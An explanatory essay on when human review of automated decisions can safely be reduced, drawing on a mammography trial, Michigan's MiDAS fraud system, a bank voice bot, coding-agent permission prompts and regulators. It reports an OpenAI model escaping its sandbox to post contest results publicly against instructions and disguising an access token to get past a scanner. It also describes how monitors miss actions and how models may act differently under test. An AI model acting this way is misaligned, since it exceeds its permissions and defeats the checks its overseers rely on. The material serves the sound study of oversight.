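Sweden's breast-screening programme normally has two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report that the trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had the standard double reading. For the other half, an AI system gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

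In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two still read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of the group's examinations had a single reader. The trial therefore removed the second human reading for most women in the group, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

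The researchers published their results in steps. After the first 80,033 women, they checked whether the new arrangement was safe. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but it was reassuring because the main worry was that detection would fall. In the table, the detection figures for the whole trial come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the other results come from Gommers and colleagues.

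| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2 per cent, about what the design would produce. Under the standard method, 100,000 examinations need 200,000 readings, but they need only about 110,000 if 90,000 of the examinations go to a single reader.

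Interval cancers were the most important result for the decision to withdraw a reading. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Some grew after the screening, but others were already visible and the readers missed them. A programme that counted only the cancers it found would omit interval cancers, just as the bank's log omits the errors the analyst misses.

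The researchers decided in advance to accept an interval-cancer rate up to 20 per cent higher than with double reading. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The upper end is inside the 20 per cent margin, so the new arrangement narrowly met the criterion. The trial doesn't establish that the new arrangement lowered the rate, because the interval includes no change and a modest increase, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12 per cent as a real reduction in later diagnoses.

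MASAI is strong evidence for the arrangement it tested, but only part of that evidence applies to the bank. The AI system also helped the remaining radiologist by marking suspicious areas, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if a hospital removed the second reader and changed nothing else. The bank's analyst is the only person who reads a closure, so ending her review would be like removing both radiologists.

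Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to that question. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI working alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. Radiologists also read the examinations, so no woman depended on the AI system alone. This made the trial a good test of detection, but it did not test withdrawing the readers.

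The Swedish researchers also waited much longer than a bank probably would. They published the interval-cancer results in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined, because the cancers that readers miss take time to appear.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went from human decisions to automated ones without intermediate stages. In October 2013 it began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to look for unemployment benefit fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software flagged a discrepancy in someone's records, sent out a questionnaire, decided whether the person had committed fraud, and then began collecting money, including from tax refunds and wages. It made the decision with logic trees, a series of fixed yes-or-no rules. Someone could receive a fraud finding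 just for not returning the questionnaire, according to an appeal ruling published by FindLaw.

The agency ran this process without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to a Detroit Free Press investigation republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The software flagged 53,633 cases in that time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). When the state re-examined 22,427 of them, it found that 20,965 (93 per cent) were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

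In August 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported a lower figure from a later, larger count, which covered 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty.

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
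| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, that is about 44,000 reversals. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

In most of the reversed cases, the agency had overpaid someone who had not intended to cheat. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an earlier announcement from that May, reported that only 5 per cent of reversals involved no overpayment. A finding of fraud could add a penalty of four times the overpayment, so an honest mistake of $2,000 could become a debt of $10,000.

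Software can often calculate an overpayment from wages and dates, but deciding whether someone lied requires reading what that person told the agency. If the agency had withdrawn review by risk class, it could have automated the calculation and kept human review for every finding of fraud.

The agency also lacked a sampling stage. If the error rate was already 85 per cent in the first month, a competent reviewer who opened ten cases at random would have expected to find eight or nine wrong, and the agency could have reviewed that many every day. Human review might have achieved less than this implies, since the state later reversed 44 per cent of the findings that had gone to the investigators. They clearly missed some errors, but the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases, so comparing 44 per cent with 85 doesn't measure how many they caught.

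The agency also did not act on the warnings it received. On 29 April 2014 an administrative law judge threw out a fraud finding against a landscaping worker and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The man had told the agency that he had quit his job, and an agency representative accepted that he had. Other judges made similar rulings that summer. Automatic decisions continued for more than 15 months after the April ruling. The agency's consultants mostly praised the system for efficiency in their 2014 reports, although they also described problems with records converted from the old system.

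The agency could have brought back human review in 2014 if it had set a trigger for doing so, such as three successful appeals for the same reason. Appeals alone would still have been a poor measure of the error rate, because fewer than 5,000 of the period's fraud cases, about 7 per cent, were settled on appeal.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia removed people from answering customers' calls, not from checking a machine's decisions. According to the Finance Sector Union, the bank switched on an AI voice bot for incoming calls in June 2025. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* explains that the bot asks callers what they need and passes them to a specialist if necessary. In late July the bank said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI* reports that the bank said the bot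 had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying in *WIN* that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. It took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised. A spokesperson said the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The union says managers also admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months.

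The union had an interest in this account, and the bank's public statement does not make clear how well the bot worked. The bot may have handled simple questions well while total calls rose for other reasons. But the bank's own figure was weak support for the cuts, because 2,000 calls a week shared among 45 people is about nine calls a day each, which seems low for a full-time call centre job.

The bank had skipped the stage at which an organisation reduces human work on a limited class of cases and watches what happens to the rest. It could have kept all 45 people while the bot handled simple queries for several months, and tracked waiting times, overtime and the number of calls that still reached staff. Less than two months after the bot's launch, it could not know whether a change in calls would last. Rising overtime would have been a good trigger to stop, and the bank already had the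 overtime figures.

### Bringing review back

Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision within weeks because the 45 employees were still there. The bank offered them their existing roles, other jobs in the bank or a payment to leave. If it had reversed the decision a year later, it would have had to recruit and train replacements. Other companies have reversed similar decisions by hiring again. Information Age notes that the payments company Klarna rehired some customer-service staff after replacing them with chatbots, and that IBM did the same in human resources.

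At the invented desk, full review takes almost 17 hours a day at five minutes a closure, which is more than two analysts can do in eight-hour days. A sample of 20 takes less than two hours, so a bank that has moved to sampling will probably keep one analyst and give her other work too. If a trigger then requires full review, she can read at most 96 of the day's 200 closures in eight hours. The other 104 must wait or take effect unread. If the bank needs three months to hire and train a colleague, about 6,500 closures will be left unread in that time or take effect without review.

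This problem would be harder for the breast-screening programme. If it adopted the MASAI arrangement and later had to restore double reading, it would need about 80 per cent more readings, and radiologists take years to train. According to ecancer, the researchers think the results could justify using AI particularly where staff are short, but programmes short of staff would also find it hardest to return to double reading.

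The remaining staff may also be out of practice, and new staff may notice more or fewer errors than their predecessors did, so the bank would need to plant errors again and remeasure the catch rate.

Reviewers also need the records. At the Michigan agency, some information did not transfer properly from the 30-year-old mainframe to MiDAS, and staff could no longer reproduce some of it even with the old system. MiDAS could not read some faxed documents because the agency stored the scans separately. Most senior managers had left by 2017, and a spokesman could not tell the Detroit Free Press whether importing the data had caused the errors. The agency resumed human checks of new fraud findings in August 2015 but took until August 2017 to finish reviewing the old ones.

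A trigger for reinstating review should therefore cover past cases as well as future ones. When the analyst finds an error in her sample, she should look for the same mistake in closures that took effect since the system was last changed. The bank needs to keep the evidence behind each closure, including what the AI system read and which version of the model it used. Otherwise, a reviewer can see only that the system marked an alert as harmless.

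The bank can prepare by training some of the investigators who handle the harder alerts to take over the review for a few weeks. This would delay their own cases, so the bank should decide beforehand which cases can wait. Until the bank has enough staff again, it could also let the AI system close only as many alerts each day as people can review. Once a year, the bank could bring back full review for a week without warning. If it can't find enough trained people for that week, it has no working fallback, and it should know this before it reduces the review further.

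## AI agents working beside human reviewers

The AI system at the invented desk reads an alert and either closes it or passes it on. An AI agent given the same alert might search the bank's records, ask the customer for an invoice, hold a payment and then release it, all before closing the alert. The bank would still need to know how often the agent makes a mistake and how often the analyst notices, but both are harder to measure with an agent.

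Some of an agent's actions can't be undone, so a check on them protects people only if it happens before the agent acts. A bank can reopen a wrongly closed alert a month later, but it may not be able to recover a payment that has left the country, and it can't unsend an email that warns a customer he is under investigation.

The agent's tasks also vary more. If it both answers letters from charities and traces chains of transfers, the bank collects few examples of each task, and an average error rate is a poor guide to the agent's accuracy on either.

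The bank should count alerts rather than actions, because the actions on one alert depend on each other. If the agent misreads an alert at the start, most of what it does next will be wrong too. At 30 actions per alert, the agent would take 6,000 actions a day, and the bank could collect 30,000 clean actions in five days, but they would cover only 1,000 alerts. Collecting 30,000 clean closures would still take 150 days, and by then the supplier may have replaced the underlying model.

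### Actions, tasks and sessions

The bank also has to choose what the analyst reviews. Some agents present a plan before they start, so she can approve both the plan and the work. A session is the full record of what the agent did on one task.

| What the analyst reviews | What she can stop | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before work starts | A bad approach | Anything the agent does that was not in the plan |
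| Each action, before the agent takes it | A single harmful action | Harm from several actions that each look ordinary |
| Each finished task | A wrong result, before the bank relies on it | Damage the agent did on the way |
| A sample of complete sessions, afterwards | Nothing in those sessions | Rare faults, and everything outside the sample |

Approving all 6,000 of the agent's actions each day would take an analyst almost 17 hours at ten seconds each, as long as reviewing all 200 finished alerts at five minutes each. Ten seconds is enough time to see that the agent is trying to send an email, but not to judge whether it should.

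An analyst could also approve a series of actions that do harm only in combination. The agent might ask to copy a customer's file to a shared folder and, an hour later, ask to give an outside supplier access to that folder. Staff do both things every day, so an analyst who saw the two requests separately could allow both, and the supplier would then have access to the file.

If the reviewer checks only finished tasks, she can see whether the agent was right to close an alert, but she can't stop an email it has already sent. A correct result can also hide a bad method, such as opening accounts the agent had no permission to see. Reading whole sessions would reveal this, but reading 20 a day at 15 minutes each would take five hours. A fault that occurs in one session in 1,000 would appear in that sample about once every 50 working days.

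People seem to examine plans more critically than single actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of Claude Code, the company's software-writing agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests to take an action but reject 39 per cent of its plans. Most single actions are probably harmless, and a user may reject a safe plan because she wants something else, so the gap doesn't measure attention precisely. Even so, it suggests that the bank should ask the analyst for fewer and larger decisions. She could approve the plan for an unusual case, approve each action the bank can't undo, and read a sample of sessions to see what the agent does in between.

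### How people use the power to approve

Claude Code's default settings originally required users to approve each action by hand, and many users gradually stopped doing so. According to a Blockchain News report on research Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The Decoder also reports the 20 per cent figure.

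Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Instead of approving actions in advance, they may have watched the agent and stepped in when something looked wrong. That can be a reasonable way to supervise work that is easy to undo. But the figures don't show whether the interruptions caught errors or just changed the instructions. An agent that doesn't stop for approval may also do more in each turn, so users could interrupt a larger share of turns and still supervise each action less.

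Growing trust may not explain the whole change. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, points out that some users may have changed the default settings because they preferred more independence. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who try the product a few times.

By June 2026, many users had weakened the check in other ways. Anthropic found that 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. These users had gradually ended human review by changing settings, probably without measuring how many errors the prompts had helped them catch.

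### When the work doubles and the reviewers don't

Review can also shrink because there is too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the software that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

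The developers reached the target in the tenth month. The average number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, AI had written about 90 per cent of the changes, according to the company's own labels. There were 3.1 times as many changes as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

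| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages apply to the same months, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing. But the number that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled the extra work mostly by approving more changes without comment.

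When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, human reviewers were about as likely to review the AI-written changes as the others. The AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to completion.

The quality measures stayed steady. The share of changes that the company had to reverse did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written bug fix or feature with another fix than with a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that such measures miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so results at other firms may differ.

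Human review is uneven in open-source software too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 collections of AI-related code. A person other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", the group with the most automated work, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

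In *On Autopilot* (2026), another study of open-source projects, most changes people made jointly with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code they were changing, and were less familiar with it, received faster approval and less scrutiny than core members.

Both kinds of evidence concern software, where automated tests catch some errors and developers can usually reverse a change. A bank has fewer such protections when an agent contacts customers or moves money. He and colleagues advise companies to decide beforehand what may proceed without human approval and to track what people no longer review, and a bank could still do both. Otherwise, if alerts at the desk tripled and the bank kept the same analysts, it would gradually come to review only some alerts without having chosen which ones.

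### Using one AI system to check another

Anthropic found that many users barely read Claude Code's permission prompts, so it largely replaced them. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans used "auto mode" by default. A separate automated check screens each action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

The company supported the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. During a coding task in a test environment, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They then gave the same commands to the automated check.

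| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6 per cent and the automated check's was 89 per cent. The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The analyst's catch rate might therefore fall within a single afternoon as well as over a year.

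The table also shows that adding the testers' review to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the check's. The commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people as well, although Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one difficult command could account for much of the pattern.

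The testers had little to lose because they were working on someone else's project in an environment built for the study, so developers protecting their own work might do better. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions. That number matters because a check that blocked every command would also have caught all 1,053. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when customers can leave it running for longer, so an independent repeat of the experiment would be valuable.

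The experiment also doesn't test for shared errors, which matter most when one AI system reviews another. The researchers planted the dangerous commands, so the results don't show whether the check would catch the agent's own mistakes. Earlier studies found that AI models' mistakes overlap more with each other's than with people's. If an agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong and the check catches 89 per cent of those errors, about one action in every 9,000 is an uncaught error. If the check catches only half because it shares the agent's misunderstandings, the rate rises to one in 2,000.

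Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work. An AI model graded the harm, so the comparison could also miss errors that the agent, the check and the grader all fail to recognise.

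In auto mode, Claude Code can return to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so these limits act as a trigger for reinstating human review. The person who takes over may not have been following the session, so she needs a record of what the agent was trying to do and why the check stopped it. Even with auto mode on, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

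A bank could use a second AI system to read every action and send the doubtful ones to the analyst. The bank would need to test the second system the same way it tests the analyst, with planted errors, real past mistakes and a random sample of the actions it let through.

### A model that OpenAI paused and partly restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew an agent's freedom to act and later restored some of it. The model could work on a problem for very long periods. A small group of staff was using it under monitoring when it began to do things that the company's tests had not revealed.

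In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results from a software contest only to an internal Slack channel, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a site where developers share code. After about an hour, the model found a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the public internet, and submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

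In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it detected an access token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never read the whole token. Someone approving these steps one by one might have found nothing wrong, but someone reading the whole session would have had a good chance of noticing the workaround, because the model had openly described it to the user and in its reasoning.

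OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and when the monitor had stepped in.

When the monitor pauses a session, the user examines the record and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. Users should have more reason to pay attention because the monitor directs them to sessions that look suspicious, but this depends on the monitor raising an alarm. The user may also be eager to see the task finished.

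OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. The company then restored limited access. When it published its account several weeks later, it had not seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way.

This is useful evidence that OpenAI repaired faults it knew about, but weak evidence about faults it had not yet seen. OpenAI does not report the number of replays, the catch rate or the false alarm rate. It also built its new tests from real incidents and judged the safeguards on past incidents, so the safeguards may do worse on new ones. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop. The command did no damage because it timed out, but a bank should be wary of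 calling such an action minor because of its outcome.

OpenAI does not describe an exit criterion it set before the pause, so outsiders can't tell how good the replay results had to be for access to resume. The company restored access with limits that let it pause the model again. A bank that had suspended an agent could likewise return it to a few kinds of task and write down what would justify adding another.

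### A run that never finishes

OpenAI controlled the model it rebuilt its safeguards around, but a bank that buys its agent may have to deal with a new model every few months. He and colleagues list three Anthropic models that the software company's developers could use, released in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026.

The break-even rule required 15,000 clean closures at the invented desk. At 200 a day, that takes 75 working days. If the supplier replaces the model every 50 working days and the bank restarts the count each time, the count never gets past 10,000, even if no version makes a mistake.

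The bank could ask the supplier to keep each version available for longer. If a version lasted 120 days, the bank could end the review after 75, but it would have only 45 days without review before the next version arrived. It would also miss any improvements, including security fixes, while it stayed on the old version.

Even when the version number stays the same, a supplier can change the model's instructions or tools, and the agent may behave differently as a result. The bank should require notice of such changes in its contract and record the exact configuration used for each decision. Otherwise, it may count 75 days as one clean run when they were several shorter runs under different configurations.

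#### Carrying over part of the evidence

Starting from zero is probably too strict, because a new version usually has much in common with the old one. The bank could instead count part of the earlier record. If it counts each old closure as half, the first version's 10,000 closures count as 5,000 when the second version arrives. Another 10,000 clean closures complete the run on day 100, just before the third version replaces the second.

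| Weight given to earlier evidence at each change of version | When the 15,000 is complete |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| One-quarter | Never |
| Half | Day 100 |
| Three-quarters | Day 88 |
| Full | Day 75 |

With a weight of w, the bank can accumulate evidence only up to a limit of 10,000 ÷ (1 − w). At a weight of one-quarter, the total levels off at about 13,300. The run can finish only if the weight is more than one-third, so a project team that wants to finish has a reason to choose a half.

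No formula gives the right weight for the agent's record from before an update. The bank could look at how earlier updates affected the agent, but a long clean record can't rule out a bad update. If one update in ten introduces a serious fault, the next version has about a one in ten chance of having one, however well earlier versions performed. Evidence about unchanged parts of the system, such as the data feeds, carries over to the new version much better than evidence about the model's judgement.

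#### Retesting on stored cases

The bank could also keep 10,000 past alerts, with all the records the agent used, and run each new version on them overnight. If the new version reaches a different verdict on 100 of them, an analyst can examine those in a little over eight hours, which is far less work than another 50 days of full review.

A new version of an AI system can be better overall and still fail on cases the old version got right. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check, suggested improvements, and then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. A bank that retested its agent only on past failures would miss these new errors, so its stored cases should include many that the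 agent previously got right.

Some cases should also stay hidden from the supplier and the project team, as Apollo's did. If they see the cases after every test, they can gradually fit the system to those cases. The store needs new cases too, because last year's alerts don't cover new methods of laundering money. The recorded verdicts can also be wrong where the analyst and the old version both missed an error.

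An agent is harder to retest on stored cases than a system that only gives a verdict. If the new version asks the customer for an invoice and the old version never did, the stored case contains no reply. Someone has to invent one, and the test result then depends partly on the invented reply. The agent may also act differently each time the same case is run. OpenAI acknowledged both problems in its own replays, which could not recreate the original conditions exactly and did not always lead to the same bad action.

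Replaying a case several times helps catch harmful actions that an agent takes only some of the time. If an agent takes a harmful action in one out of five attempts at a case, a single replay has an 80 per cent chance of missing it. The chance that ten replays all miss it is 11 per cent. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a clean record under observation can overstate their reliability.

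#### Restarting only for high-risk actions

After an update, the bank could also bring back full review only for actions where a mistake would do serious damage. The analyst might approve every release of a held payment, while the agent continued to close small alerts with only a sample of them checked.

But serious actions are often rare, so evidence about them accumulates slowly. Suppose the agent releases ten held payments each working day, a wrong release costs $50,000 on average, and a proper check costs $4. The break-even rule then requires 37,500 clean releases. Collecting them would take 15 years and span about 75 versions of the model, so the bank should treat human approval of these payments as permanent.

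This approach also relies on a correct list of dangerous actions. A new version of the agent might use a harmless-looking tool in a way the old version never did, or do damage through several low-risk steps. So the bank needs to read some sessions in full after every update, including sessions with no listed actions.

None of these methods is enough alone, but combining them can offset some of their weaknesses. At each update, the bank could retest the new version on stored cases, review every alert for the first ten days, and then return to sampling if it finds nothing serious. A person would still have to approve actions the bank can't undo. Ten days of full review cost $8,000, compared with $40,000 for all 50 days. Even if the analyst noticed no errors in 2,000 closures, the bank could rule out only a rate of noticed errors above about one in 670. The bank could therefore use the ten days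 to check for a badly broken update, but it would be less certain about small changes than after the original 75-day run.

### Banks and their supervisors

Banks already use agents, but they vary in how much they disclose about human review. Commerzbank says its staff make all the judgments, while Starling has not disclosed how much of its alert agent's work people check. Without further detail, "human in the loop" could mean anything from a full investigation to a click on "approve".

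PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that US examiners were asking about AI during routine bank examinations. By October their questions had become more specific, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Unnamed sources said three US agencies wanted to know what limits banks place on AI agents, who monitors and approves their actions, and how banks can shut the agents down. The agencies declined to comment.

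The agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk does not cover generative or agentic AI. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said in May that she expected banks' other risk-management practices to support the use of these systems, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, but the framework concentrates on generative and agentic systems. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The law firm Jones Day points out in *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) that examiners may still refer to it when they inspect a bank.

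Under the framework, examiners look mainly at what could happen if a system fails, how freely it can act and how well people oversee it, and less at how sophisticated the technology is. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), another law firm's summary, gives the OCC's example that a simple agent with permission to start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Examiners also consider whether the bank can reverse an action. The most critical of the framework's four illustrative risk tiers covers systems with considerable autonomy that could affect customers or the bank's finances.

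An agent that closed alerts at the invented desk without approval could well fall into that top tier. If it only prepared recommendations for the analyst, it would probably rank lower, provided she actually reviewed them. The OCC asks whether the people overseeing higher-risk systems have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). An analyst with 6,000 approvals a day would hardly be able to intervene in practice, even though she had the authority.

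According to Steptoe, the OCC's framework also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with model updates, new instructions or a supplier's modifications. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that suppliers may change the underlying model without any change to the bank's contract. The framework mentions human approval for consequential decisions, records that allow the bank to reconstruct what an agent did, and ways to suspend an agent or reverse its actions. These could help an examiner judge the desk's arrangements, but the framework sets no requirements, so it can't settle how many clean cases the bank needs or how much of its record still counts after an update.

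In April 2026, the OCC promised that the agencies would issue a joint request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They had apparently not issued it by late November.

FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate FDIC request about its examinations of banks' information technology. The request mentions agentic AI among the new risks and recognises that banks may need flexibility to test new technology before fully integrating it into critical systems. The FDIC also asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments. A bank that runs human review beside an agent could answer with its measured catch rate, its exit criterion and its plan for the next model update.
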